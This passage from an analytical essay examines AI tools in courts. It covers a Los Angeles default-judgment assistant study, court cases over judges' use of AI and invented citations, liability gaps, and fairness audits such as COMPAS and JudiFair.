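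The same courts now use language models. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* lists the Chinese language model DeepSeek among the tools in the country's justice system, alongside software that predicts sentences. Luo describes systems that draft whole judgments from templates, including the facts, reasoning and verdict, and calls them experimental but growing rapidly. Judges in one Jiangsu court said the platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room for their own views.

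Drafting and warnings could reinforce each other. A draft built from a template will probably be close to the norm and trigger no alert, while a judge who rewrites it does extra work and may then have to explain the result. Judges may therefore send out most drafts unchanged, even if they are free to edit every word.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

Defendants respond to only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When they don't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court may grant with nobody there to point out that a document is missing. Court staff review as many as 30,000 such requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

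The researchers first measured how often this review fails. They took 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts from lenders. Three trained law students independently checked each case against guidelines written with the court's judges and attorneys, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority view counted as correct. They found that 4% of the judgments should not have been granted, for instance because the claim was too old. Another 10% should have been for a smaller sum, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have fixed before judgment.

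That audit also sets the project apart from judgment prediction. A model trained on the court's past decisions would have learned to approve nearly everything, because the court did. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. Worledge and colleagues therefore used the students' fresh reviews as labels. The reviewers disagreed fairly often about a few requirements, so these labels have errors too, but they at least reflect what the law requires rather than what a hurried court did.

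The Default Assistant, as they call their software, never proposes a judgment as a whole. It breaks the law into seven requirements and gives a recommendation on each, though a case that passes all seven is in effect ready to grant. It works through a file, which averages 55 pages, as follows:

1. Software turns the scanned pages into text and stores each page separately.
2. For each part of a requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
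3. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
4. The software looks for each passage in the original file and discards any that it can't find there.
5. The model uses the remaining passages to write "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and citations.

The reviewer can click on a citation and see the passage highlighted on the original page. For example, the assistant might report that the debtor's last payment was on 4 December 2022 and cite page 2 of the complaint. The creditor has four years from that date to sue, so the reviewer needs to check the payment date against the page and the evidence, and look at the filing date.

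To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave half of them access to it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The table shows how often the students and the assistant were right, separately and together.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and suing in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
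| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points (6.0%) more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences were not statistically significant. In the bail studies, judges who overrode the tool usually did worse than the tool would have done alone.

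The gain is less impressive for the errors that matter most. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students alone rejected 8 of these requests, and students with the assistant rejected 9. The clearest benefit to debtors was in spotting sums that were too high, where the score rose from 11 out of 18 to 17. Much of the remaining improvement came from fewer wrong rejections, which fell from 18% to 9% of cases with no defect serious enough to stop the judgment. That is a real improvement, but it mainly helps debt buyers, and this court's problem was that it rejected too few requests.

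To study over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues looked at cases where the assistant was wrong. Students caught most of its mistakes but accepted some in cases that unaided students got right. This happened across the requirements, but in only a few cases for each. The assistant was right about 93% of the time, and the students using it about 94%. By the override formula, if they corrected between half and all of its errors, they kept between 93% and 97% of its correct advice. Few studies of judges and risk scores allow even that rough an estimate.

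The design probably helped, because evidence that people can check may reduce the misplaced trust that free-form explanations tend to create. Citations are less useful for catching omissions. If the assistant quotes a sentence showing that a company bought the debt but misses a gap in the records thirty pages later, the reviewer sees an accurate quote supporting a wrong conclusion. Six reviews in each group involved a faulty ownership record, and the students found half of the faults with or without help.

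Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the assistant treated defendants differently by name. In 155 cases, they replaced the defendant's name on every page with names commonly associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men, and ran each case eight times. The largest average difference in accuracy was 0.76 percentage points, between women's and men's names. The researchers suggest that factual questions with quoted evidence leave little room for bias, but caution that addresses or spending patterns might still introduce it. The test covered only the assistant, so it can't show whether students treated the names alike when they reviewed its advice.

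Worledge and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the trial. The students lacked the months of experience that court staff have, but they worked from an explicit checklist, which court staff do not have in a standard form, and had more than twice as long per case. People who use the assistant for months might come to trust it too much or too little. Software that encodes today's requirements may make it harder for the court to change them. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which could answer some of these questions.

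### Time, evidence and freedom to disagree

The students in Los Angeles probably had more real control than the judges in Malaysia or China, mainly because they could check the advice quickly, it seems. If the assistant gave a date, they could open the page to confirm it. A magistrate in Sabah who sees "nine months, 52.56%" has no such page to check. The region's chief judge told Liew that reading the past decisions lawyers submit takes at least an hour, while the tool needs only minutes. But a magistrate would need to read those decisions to judge whether nine months was sensible, so part of the time saved is time that would have gone into checking the recommendation.

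Chinese judges are better off in this respect because the software shows them actual past judgments, though court authorities often define which cases count as similar. Judges can read these cases and conclude that theirs is different, but they aren't free to act on that conclusion without consequences for themselves. The Malaysian magistrates seem to have that freedom. They departed from the tool in most cases, but based on little more than their own sense of what the case deserved.

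The students had both, along with ten minutes per request and no superior who preferred one answer. The court's staff may have less of each. If managers use the 25.9% time saving to cut review from four minutes to three, staff will open fewer of the cited pages. Some of the benefit may not need AI, since unaided students with a checklist and ten minutes rejected more bad requests than the court had. Spending six more minutes on each of 30,000 requests would take 3,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time attorneys, which is not a large addition for the biggest trial court in the United States. The assistant would still make that time more productive.

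The method would carry over only partly to criminal sentencing. A judge can find in the file whether a creditor sued within four years, but not whether the man in the scooter case deserves five months or seven. The file should still show what the scooter was worth, whether he confessed before or after the police found the buyer, and whether his family repaid the owner. A judge in a hurry can miss any of these facts. An assistant could check each one and cite the page without recommending a sentence. It would do less than a tool that predicts the judgment, but a judge could verify everything it offered.

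## Who answers for a wrong judgment

Most rules on AI in court make the judge responsible, and India's draft makes the officer who used the tool solely accountable. An appeal court can correct a wrong judgment, a disciplinary body can punish the judge, and a civil court can order somebody to pay damages. The legal profession's regulator can punish a lawyer who contributed to the mistake.

These forms can occur separately. An appeal court can shorten a sentence without blaming anyone, and a disciplinary body can reprimand a judge while the sentence stands. Only correction and damages help the person who was wrongly sentenced, so a court could hold its judges strictly to account without helping that person.

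### Judicial immunity and the Nevada case

In August 2026 a US federal court ruled on a claim that a judge had handed a whole decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California, was representing himself in a family case before Mari Parlade, a state judge in Nevada. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Parlade combined five of his motions in one document and denied them all as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had read the motions and that Parlade had not checked the result, and he sued her for violating his right to a fair tribunal.

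The evidence that Parlade used AI was thin, and a clerk skimming for a line in capitals could have made the same mistake. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, notes that no fact in the ruling supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. Phillips had also brought at least ten federal suits over events in the state courts, all unsuccessful, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

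Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. She relied on judicial immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a judge for damages over a judicial act, even one that was mistaken, malicious or beyond the judge's authority. The exceptions are acts that are not judicial in nature and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips invoked both, arguing that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act and that a judge who delegates the whole decision has no jurisdiction to issue it.

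As quoted in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered* (2026), Navarro considered whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before that judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute was about Phillips's own case, and he did not allege that anything happened outside chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

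These questions concern the kind of act, not how the judge reached the decision, so a judge who tossed a coin would probably be immune too. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an Indiana judge was immune even though he had approved, without a hearing or the girl's knowledge, a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilized.

Judicial immunity is meant to send unhappy litigants to a higher court instead of letting them sue the judge. If they could sue, judges would have a reason to favour whichever side was more likely to sue. The rule also covers sentencing. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal of a damages claim over a judge's sentencing rulings. In *Sieber v. District of Columbia*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said that immunity extends to court staff whose work is an integral part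 of judging. That would probably include a clerk who ran the software.

The exceptions to judicial immunity are narrow. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing of teen* (2026) reports that immunity did not cover Judge Kenneth King, who had put a 15-year-old through a mock hearing for falling asleep on a field trip. Immunity would apparently still protect an American judge who let AI decide a real case.

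Phillips's argument has some merit, because immunity exists to protect a judge's independent judgment, and a judge who exercised none has nothing to protect. But any losing party could allege that the judge exercised none, and testing the claim would mean searching the judge's drafts and software history, which is the process immunity is meant to spare judges. Navarro's ruling seems right about damages, although it is one trial court's decision that other courts need not follow.

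The ruling makes the remaining remedies more important. Reason's account lists an appeal in the state courts, a petition for a writ (an order from a higher court to a lower one), and disciplinary proceedings. Appeal judges could easily deal with the missing capitals, because they could look at the motions. The alleged delegation would be much harder for them to deal with, because they would see the order and the file but not how Parlade had produced the order.

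### Error, delegation or concealment

The High Court of South Africa faced that difficulty in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a practising lawyer who sits temporarily, refused, and later ordered that the children stay at their school while the father sought a further appeal. The father's lawyers found 11 discrepancies in the later judgment. Some citations led to the wrong case, and some quotations included passages from other judgments. One case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*, which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs, did not exist.

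Three judges in Johannesburg dismissed the father's appeal on 31 July 2026. Two of them, Wright and Mahosi, held that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Counsel for both parents had agreed that the order was not a nullity, whatever the acting judge had done.

The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have held that this violated section 34 of the Constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court.

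Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, calls her judgment the leading discussion of this risk in the common law world, but the discussion is a conditional remark by one of three judges. The error she corrected was one of law. The father was entitled to a decision based on law that exists, so she reconsidered the question using real cases and reached the same answer.

India's Supreme Court was much stricter four weeks earlier, in a banking dispute that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the outcome, and sent the dispute back for a fresh decision. This rule deters carelessness better than the Johannesburg approach, but it would have reopened the dispute over the children's schooling mid-year because of citations that made no difference to where they belonged. Prisoners would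 more often welcome a rule that reopens their cases.

The Labour Court in Johannesburg also based its decision on a legal error. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a commissioner who handles workplace disputes had relied on a non-existent judgment, apparently without checking what an AI tool gave him. The judge criticized this, but the commissioner's ruling was void because insolvency law barred the proceedings, and it would have been void even if every citation had been real.

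The clearest case of a court annulling a judgment because the judge delegated the decision comes from Argentina. In October 2025 a criminal appeal court in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, threw out a robbery conviction that carried two and a half years in prison. The trial judgment still contained a chatbot's note that a section had been re-edited, without citations, and was ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges held that a judge may not delegate the decision, and objected that they could not trace how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. They did not find the man innocent, but ordered a new trial before a different judge.

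Concealment therefore mattered in Chubut because it left the appeal judges unable to rule out delegation. If the judge had recorded what he asked the chatbot and what he changed afterwards, they could have checked whether he had used it only to polish his own text, and the conviction might have survived.

Milo writes that he drafted an arbitrator's award as a trainee in 1999, and the losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the arbitrator had directed and revised the draft and the parties had agreed to the assistance. Its test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment". That is a sensible test for AI as well, but applying it requires knowing how the decision was made.

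Even when a judge discloses using AI, it can be unclear which case he used it in. A US trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI as an adjunct in a Texas election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeal court that later reviewed one of his election rulings was unsure whether that was the case he meant.

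Predicted judgments would be harder still to trace, because they need not leave an invented case or a stray line of chatbot text behind.

### Discipline of judges and penalties for lawyers

Opperman referred the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, because the system for disciplining judges did not fit an acting judge well. The statute's definition of a judge includes acting judges, and the judicial conduct committee has heard complaints against some. But the constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones, and the gap is widest once an acting judge's term ends. Courts usually just decline to renew the appointment. Opperman objected that this imposes no sanction, puts no finding on the public record, and does not protect the person's future clients.

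Lawyers face quicker consequences than judges. Daily Maverick (2026) describes two South African cases in which judges referred lawyers to their regulator for citing invented cases, and accepted neither urgency nor an apology as an excuse. The ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* quotes Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, as saying that lawyers are sanctioned for their mistakes, while a judge's mistake "becomes the law".

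Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew opinions containing made-up citations in 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern and a law clerk had used AI and that the judges had missed the errors. The federal courts' administrative office says judges are accountable for all the work they do with AI, but Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* found that the office would not share the interim guidance it had given them. This makes it hard for outsiders to hold judges to that guidance.

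Professional penalties work reasonably well against invented cases because any lawyer can look up a citation and confirm that the case does not exist. They work badly against predictions because a wrong forecast does not prove that the lawyer gave poor advice. If a defence lawyer told the man with the scooter to plead guilty because software forecast a light sentence, and the forecast was wrong, the man would have to show that a competent lawyer would have advised him differently. In most places he would also need a separate negligence claim to get any money.

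### What makers and buyers owe

So far, everyone facing consequences works in or around the courtroom, but the company that built the tool and the authority that bought it have more influence over its errors than any single judge has.

Secrecy is one reason the makers of these tools escape responsibility for wrong judgments. In Loomis, the Wisconsin justices decided it was enough that a defendant could check the answers used to calculate a secret score. That would let a defendant correct a wrong date of birth, but it would not show that the tool gave too much weight to age.

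A federal judge in Texas took a firmer line on a similar secret algorithm in 2017. Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's algorithm and could dismiss those with low scores, though neither the teachers nor the district could verify the calculations. The judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead. He reasoned that the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the remedy for an unfair policy of relying on a secret score was to end the policy. Under this reasoning, the buyer bears the consequences of choosing a product it cannot check. The argument should be at least as strong when the score can lengthen a prison sentence.

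Suing the maker of an AI tool is difficult. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed an action by a lawyer whom court officials had referred for discipline over AI-generated errors in a brief. According to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026), the officials had immunity, and the judge declined to hear the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI. The ruling leaves open whether such a claim could succeed in a state court.

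The European Union's new product liability directive looks more promising at first. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker's liability does not shrink if a third party also contributed to the damage, so a company could not pay less by blaming the judge.

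But the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover loss of liberty, and according to the preamble, discrimination does not by itself trigger liability. Someone who spent seven extra months in prison could claim for a diagnosed depression that resulted, but not for the imprisonment itself.

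A second proposal, the AI liability directive, might have helped more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants must now rely on each country's ordinary law of fault, which usually requires them to prove what went wrong inside a system they have never seen.

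As deployers under the EU's AI Act, courts have duties to regulators and the public, but these duties do not entitle a wrongly sentenced person to compensation. The Act also lets each member state decide whether, and how much, to fine public bodies.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control, which protects the system and its makers. She names this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

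One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. They made serious mistakes, and public discussion focused more on those than on a design that did nearly all the flying and then handed control back at the most difficult moment.

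A judge with a few minutes to review a prediction is in a similar position, but has protections that pilots lack. An American judge can't be sued, and few disciplinary bodies punish an ordinary mistake. Others involved in the case may be blamed instead. In *FJL v TGO*, the acting judge's text attributed some of the wrong references to the mother's junior counsel, who had supplied none of them. Opperman noted that the episode had caused her "much strife", and the lawyers on both sides made sure the court cleared her. Much of the harm falls on the litigant, who had no control over the tool.

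Defenders of the present rules can reply that a named judge must be responsible for each judgment so that it can be contested. If a developer, a procurement office and a judge shared responsibility, each could blame the others, and the defendant would have no reasons to challenge on appeal. Opperman's survey of guidance in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States supports this, since the guidance in all four treats the duty to reason and decide as one that a judge cannot delegate.

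That is a good argument for naming the judge, but not for naming only the judge, so the word "solely" in India's draft is a weakness. After a plane crash, the airline has to compensate the families up to a fixed limit even if it was not at fault, but this does not make the captain any less responsible for flying the plane.

### Fourteen months instead of seven

Suppose the summary given to the tool omits that the scooter thief's family repaid the owner. The tool predicts fourteen months, but a judge who knew about the repayment would have given seven. The judge has six minutes for the file, sees that the charge is right and the number looks normal, and imposes fourteen months. The table shows who answers for the error in China, where the scooter case is set.

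| Form | Who answers | Who could have prevented the error | What the man gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction on appeal | Nobody personally; a higher court changes the sentence | The judge, or whoever allowed six minutes | Up to seven months of freedom, if he appeals in time and the court notices the omission |
| Discipline | The judge, mainly for deliberate violations or gross negligence | The same people | Nothing |
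| Damages | Probably nobody | The judge, the maker and the court that bought the tool | Probably nothing |
| Professional penalties | His lawyer, if the lawyer neglected to raise the repayment | The lawyer | Nothing directly |

His only realistic hope is to have the judgment corrected. Chinese appeal courts normally have to decide within a few months, so he would probably get a decision before serving his full sentence, though in a slower system he might not. The greater danger is that he never learns of the omission, because fourteen months is a lawful sentence for this theft and the written reasons may look complete.

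A claim for damages would fail for a different reason. China's State Compensation Law pays people who served a sentence and were then acquitted on retrial. The man did steal the scooter, so he would not qualify merely because his sentence was too long. In the United States he could not sue the judge, and in the EU the product liability directive would not count his lost months as damage.

The court authority that bought the tool and set the workload could have prevented the error more easily than anyone else, by allowing more time or checking the summaries that went into the tool, but it is not accountable under any of the four forms.

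### Closing the gaps

The easiest fix is to show both parties the prediction and the text it was based on before sentencing. The man's lawyer could then point out that the repayment was missing. Magistrates in Sabah already show the recommendation to both sides, though not how the tool weighed each factor. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will help somewhat once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. It lets people affected by certain decisions ask what role the system played, but only after the decision, when the man may already be in prison.

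Logs would help with the cases that disclosure misses. A court could record the input, the prediction, when the judge opened it, and any provisional sentence the judge had entered before then. An appeal court could then see that the judge had chosen seven months before seeing the prediction and fourteen afterwards, or had signed after six minutes. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is less than half of this man's sentence, so courts should keep them at least until the sentence and any appeal are over.

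Judges have reason to fear a log of every departure from the norm, since their superiors could use it for the kind of supervision that Chinese courts practise. One answer is to open the log only to the parties, the appeal court and outside auditors. This would make it less useful for disciplining judges, but discipline does the least for the defendant.

The table leaves out the procuring authority, which could be given duties of its own. A court administration could be required to publish the tool's error rates on cases like those it will handle, set a minimum review time, and refuse any contract that would prevent a defendant's expert from examining the method. South Africa's judges resolved in July 2026 that the judiciary should keep control of developing, buying and using AI in the courts. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, reports that their policy was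 still a draft in October. Judicial control protects the courts' independence from the government, but it would also mean that judges hear any claim about a tool the judiciary bought.

Compensation should probably come from a public fund, without anyone having to prove fault. The state could pay when an appeal court shortens a sentence and the log shows that the judge had followed a prediction based on a mistake. The fund would also have to cover sentences close to the prediction, because a judge could avoid a rule that required an exact match by adding or subtracting a month. Governments may object to the cost, but the fund would pay out little if wrong predictions are rare, and frequent errors would give the authority a good reason to stop using the tool.

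## What a fairness audit can and cannot show

An appeal can correct one sentence, but it rarely reveals a pattern across cases. The man with the scooter might learn that the tool overlooked his family's repayment, but he can't find out whether it also gives longer terms to people like him. *Towards Just AI* (Dou and Dou, 2025) explains why victims of discrimination by court software have trouble noticing it. A defendant would have to find a similar case with a different outcome, and the software weighs so many factors that it is hard to show two cases are alike. The result also looks like neutral mathematics, so many people never suspect discrimination.

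To find this kind of discrimination, auditors have to look at many cases together. They usually either sort real cases by group and compare how often the tool was wrong about each group, or change one detail of a case, such as the defendant's ethnicity, and see whether the output changes.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

The best-known comparison of error rates is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). The news organization's journalists used Florida's open-records law to obtain risk scores from Broward County for 2013 and 2014, then searched public records to see whom the police had arrested again within two years. The table gives their results for Black and white defendants, counting medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

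| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasized the last two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended the tool by citing the second row. A higher-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups, so the tool came close to predictive parity.

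Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results follow from each other when the base rates differ. The false positive rate (FPR) depends on the group's base rate p, the share of positive predictions that are right (PPV), and the share of real cases the tool misses (FNR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

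If PPV is the same for two groups and p is not, then FPR and FNR cannot both be the same.

In an invented example, a tool predicts whether a court will send a defendant to prison or suspend the sentence. It covers two groups of 1,000 defendants, and courts imprison more people in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to prison | 500 | 200 |
| Given a suspended sentence | 500 | 800 |
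| Prison predictions that were right | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Prison cases the tool caught | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Suspended sentences wrongly predicted as prison | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The tool satisfies predictive parity but not equalized odds. Among people whose sentences the court suspended, those in group A were four times as likely as others to have been wrongly predicted to go to prison.

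A developer who tries to close that gap has to give up something else. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%, the tool could make only 25 false prison predictions in that group. If it still caught 400 prison cases, 94% of its prison predictions for group A would be right, against 80% for group B. If 80% of its prison predictions for group A were still right, it could make only 100 correct ones and would miss the other 400 prison cases. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% while keeping 80% of its prison predictions right is impossible, because that would require 640 correct predictions and only 200 people in group B went to prison.

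The right measure depends on what the auditor wants to know. A judge who sees a prediction of prison needs to know how often such predictions are right, and under predictive parity they are right equally often for both groups. A defendant who ought to get a suspended sentence cares about the chance that the tool wrongly predicts prison, which is the false positive rate. For a tool that might push judges toward prison, the false positive rate seems the better place to start, since it concerns the people the tool could harm. But a gap in that rate does not prove that the tool is at fault. In the example, the gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, so the auditor has to ask why courts imprison so many more people in group A.

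Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on whom the police arrest. If the police arrest Black people more readily, some of COMPAS's "correct" predictions are products of policing. Critics of fairness rules say that equalizing error rates makes predictions less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy at predicting arrests is the wrong standard. They also found that models like COMPAS amplified the racial bias in the data. Their argument about arrests is good, but it also weakens ProPublica's case, because ProPublica's error rates rely on the same arrests.

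The difficulty is greater for predicted judgments because the courts produce the base rate. Suppose that 150 of the 500 prisoners in group A went to prison only because judges were harsher on their group. A tool that caught 80% of all prison cases would have predicted prison for about 120 of them, and the audit would count those predictions as correct. A fair court would have kept 650 people in group A out of prison. The tool predicted prison for about 220 of them, or 34%, although the audit reported a false positive rate of 20%. Comparing predictions with past judgments cannot reveal this, because the judgments are themselves unfair.

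### JudiFair

A counterfactual test avoids the problem of base rates by comparing a case with an altered copy of itself. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents JudiFair, a test of this kind built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) calls it the first large-scale effort to evaluate the fairness of language models in judicial use.

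Hu and colleagues chose 65 attributes, which their paper calls "labels", that should not affect a sentence. Some describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, ethnicity, education and household registration, which records whether a Chinese citizen is officially rural or urban. Others describe the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out crimes where the law makes an attribute relevant, as a defendant's job can be in a bribery case.

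The 65 attributes have 161 possible values, so the 1,100 judgments produce 177,100 versions. The researchers made each version by rewriting the sentence that stated the attribute. If the scooter case were in the set, one version would say that the thief had a rural registration and another that he had an urban one, with everything else unchanged. The researchers gave each version to a language model separately, so that the model could not compare them. The prompt told the model to act as a judge who knew Chinese law and to sentence the defendant. They tested 16 models, 15 of them at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers least random.

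One of the paper's three measures is inconsistency, the share of judgments in which the output changes when the attribute does, averaged over all the attributes. At temperature 0 it was over 15% on average, though the paper also describes it as around 18%. Inconsistency is not necessarily bias, because a model might add a month to a woman's sentence in one case and subtract a month in the next. Language models can also give different answers to identical text, even at temperature 0. The measure does not separate this noise from the effect of the attribute, though a defendant would have reason to object to either.

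Bias means that the changes lean in one direction. The researchers estimated it with a regression for each attribute:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × (attribute value) + β(case) + ε

The sentence is in months, and the logarithm keeps a few very long terms from dominating the result. Each original judgment gets its own constant, β, which accounts for everything specific to that case, such as how much the thief stole. α is the average effect of changing the attribute, γ is a general constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If α for rural registration were 0.05, a seven-month term would become about 7.4 months.

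Comparing each attribute's other values with its reference value gives 96 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if no attribute had any effect. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely each model's number of significant results would be by chance alone. For 14 of the 15 models, chance was not a plausible explanation. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but all the values of one attribute share the same reference version, so the real probabilities are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

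The direction of the bias often matched what earlier research had found in human judges. When the defendant's sex affected the predictions, the models were generally more lenient with women, and when household registration did, they tended to be harsher on rural defendants. Sexual orientation sometimes had an effect too. Chinese judgments rarely mention it, so the models may have learned that bias from sources other than court records.

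The last measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, applies the same regression to the model's error, the gap between its sentence and the court's. Suppose the court gave 150 months, and a model proposes 100 if the defendant is a man and 200 if a woman. The model is biased, but its errors are equally large. If it proposed 150 for the man and 200 for the woman, its errors would be unequal as well. Fourteen of the 15 models also failed this test.

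The models' predicted sentences were off by about 65 months on average, which would rule the models out as predictors even if they had been perfectly fair. But the more accurate models also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues infer that a model that learns the patterns in real judgments also learns their inequities. That may well be right, but the bias of accurate models may just be easier to detect. The study counted attributes with significant effects, and a steady difference is harder to detect in a model whose answers vary more. The more inconsistent models did show fewer biased attributes.

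The result is also a count of how many attributes had an effect, which is less useful to a court than how many months they added. With over a thousand pairs of cases, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The name-swap test in Los Angeles is easier to act on because it measured the size of the differences.

### Audits of newer models

JudiFair mostly tested small and mid-sized models that do not reason at length before they answer. Newer models were no fairer than older ones in that sample, but the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable than the ones it tested. Researchers have since tested some newer models, though on narrower questions.

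*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) also changed one detail at a time, such as the prestige of a person's occupation. People are prone to a halo effect, in which an irrelevant good quality makes someone seem less guilty or less deserving of punishment. The language models showed less of this effect than humans do, but a stronger tendency to see victims as especially virtuous. The models differed from one another, and their answers varied from run to run, so a court could not rely on a result for one model when it buys another.

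Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, collected 19,800 outputs from 11 frontier models handling emergency calls. Bias appeared when it was unclear how serious an incident was, and largely disappeared when the call made this clear. Gender bias was much stronger in Mandarin than in English, and race bias was stronger in English. Dispatching police differs from sentencing, but the findings suggest that a court should test its tool on borderline cases, such as thefts that could lead to either prison or a suspended sentence, written in the language the court works in. A test made up of only clear cases could miss bias where the tool's advice matters most.

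A small average effect in a fairness audit can hide a larger effect on one outcome. *From Arraignment to Resolution* reports a counterfactual test of a model that predicts what will happen at the next hearing in a criminal case in one American city. Changing the defendant's race shifted the model's probabilities by 0.0009 on average, compared with 0.0032 for changing the number of earlier cases. The model predicts 20 kinds of event, so a noticeable shift in one of them would barely change the average. When the defendant was Black, the model gave a higher chance that the court would appoint a public defender or find probable cause for the charge. The researchers say this test does not show whether the model's error rates are equal across groups.

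A tool can pass a counterfactual test and fail a comparison of error rates. If the defendant's sex is not an input, changing it can't change the output. Yet among people whom COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, ProPublica found that 61.2% of the men were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk of rearrest. Northpointe had a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. An auditor who ran only the counterfactual test would have missed this error, which came from ignoring sex.

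### Missing records, small groups and proxies

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor has to know who belongs to each one, but courts often don't record ethnicity. FairLex, a benchmark that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, compared how well models performed for different groups in legal datasets from several jurisdictions, including a dataset from the European Court of Human Rights. It could use only the attributes in the records, such as sex, age or region.

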